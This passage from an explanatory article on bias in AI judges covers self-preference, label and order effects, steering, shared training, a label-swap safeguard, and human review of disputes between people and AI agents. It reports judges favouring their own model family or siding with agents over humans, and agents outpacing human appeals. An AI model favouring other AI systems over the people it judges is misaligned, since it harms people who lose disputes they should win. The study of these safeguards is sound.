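Researchers can also change the judge itself through steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behavior in some direction. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack, and it can reverse correct decisions. According to Mahbub and Feng, a steering method by Roytburg and colleagues reversed roughly half of the decisions in which a judge had rightly preferred its own answer. Mahbub and Feng's own method, synonym replacement, did less damage. It raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges, though it lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points.

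Training two models on the same data can make them less partial toward themselves. *Beyond the Surface* trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, and self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. In the versions that their developers had trained separately, it was 6.1 points for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. The researchers suggest that shared training data makes the models write and judge more alike.

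That would help in a contest between two models, but perhaps not in a dispute with a human. Models that write and judge alike have more similar tastes, so a panel of them would be less varied and the human's prose might stand out more. For disputes, it might be better to train the judge on pairs that differ only in label or wording, and reward it for giving the same verdict on both. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that this could take many examples. Ordinary training did worse than fitted weights for all four judges they compared with 256 reference verdicts from each source, but better for three of them with all the available data.

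### The swap test as a safeguard

The label swap that researchers use to measure bias can also guard against it in real cases. The model judges the dispute once with the correct labels and once with the labels swapped. The verdict stands if the same side wins both times, and otherwise a person decides.

For 1,000 cases, this takes 2,000 runs of the judge. If a third of the verdicts flip, which is close to the 32.5% in the Queneau experiment, a person has to decide about 333 cases and the other 667 verdicts stand. At 20 minutes per case, that is 111 hours of work, compared with 333 hours if people decided every case.

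The label won't have caused every flip. A judge that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time will give different verdicts across two runs in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, or 180 of the 1,000, even if nothing changes between the runs. A person should probably review these cases anyway, because the judge's verdicts on them are inconsistent. The project can find out how many flips the labels add by also running some cases twice with the same labels and comparing the flip rates.

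The two runs should present the parties in the same order, because changing the order can cause many more flips. In *Who Judges Matters*, changing the order reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of the Gemma judge's. The random inconsistency described above can't produce a rate over 50%, so Gemma must have been following the order of the parties. A project with such a judge should replace it rather than send most of its cases to people.

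A verdict that stays the same after the swap can still be biased, because the agent's prose is the same in both runs. *Who Judges Matters* provides some evidence of this. Among verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped, judges favored their own family by 21.1 points, about three times the overall figure. The difference is partly because the overall figure counts every reversed verdict as a tie. The stable verdicts also came disproportionately from certain judges, so 21.1 points isn't a corrected estimate of the bias.

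If the judge wrongly sided with the agent because of its writing in 5% of the 667 consistent cases, 33 people would lose disputes they should have won, and the swap test would detect none of these errors. Judging each dispute a third time, with both statements rewritten in the same style, could catch some of them but would add 1,000 runs.

### Review by a person

Finally, Germani and Spitale advise having a person review the model's work, especially when it affects people. Spitale goes further in the University of Zurich press release, saying models should be "useful assistants, but never judges".

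Human reviewers can share the judge's biases, since labels also swayed people in the Queneau and fallacy experiments. A reviewer should therefore first decide the merits without seeing the labels or the model's verdict, and can then consider who the parties are if the project's rules make that relevant.

The losing side should also be able to appeal to a person, because the swap test misses cases in which the judge is consistently wrong. Appeals may favor agents, though, because the loser has to notice the mistake and have time to contest it, and an agent can write in seconds an appeal that may take a volunteer an evening. A project could limit the number of appeals per party, or automatically review rulings against humans who don't respond.

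Random checks would cover people who never appeal. Suppose a reviewer decides 50 of the 667 consistent cases without seeing the verdicts and disagrees with the judge in 12. If the judge sided with the agent in 11 of those 12, chance would be unlikely to explain it, provided humans and agents had won about equally often in the sample. The project would still have to work out whether the judge favored agents or the reviewer favored humans. In cases like the one about old dates, it could run the code to find out.
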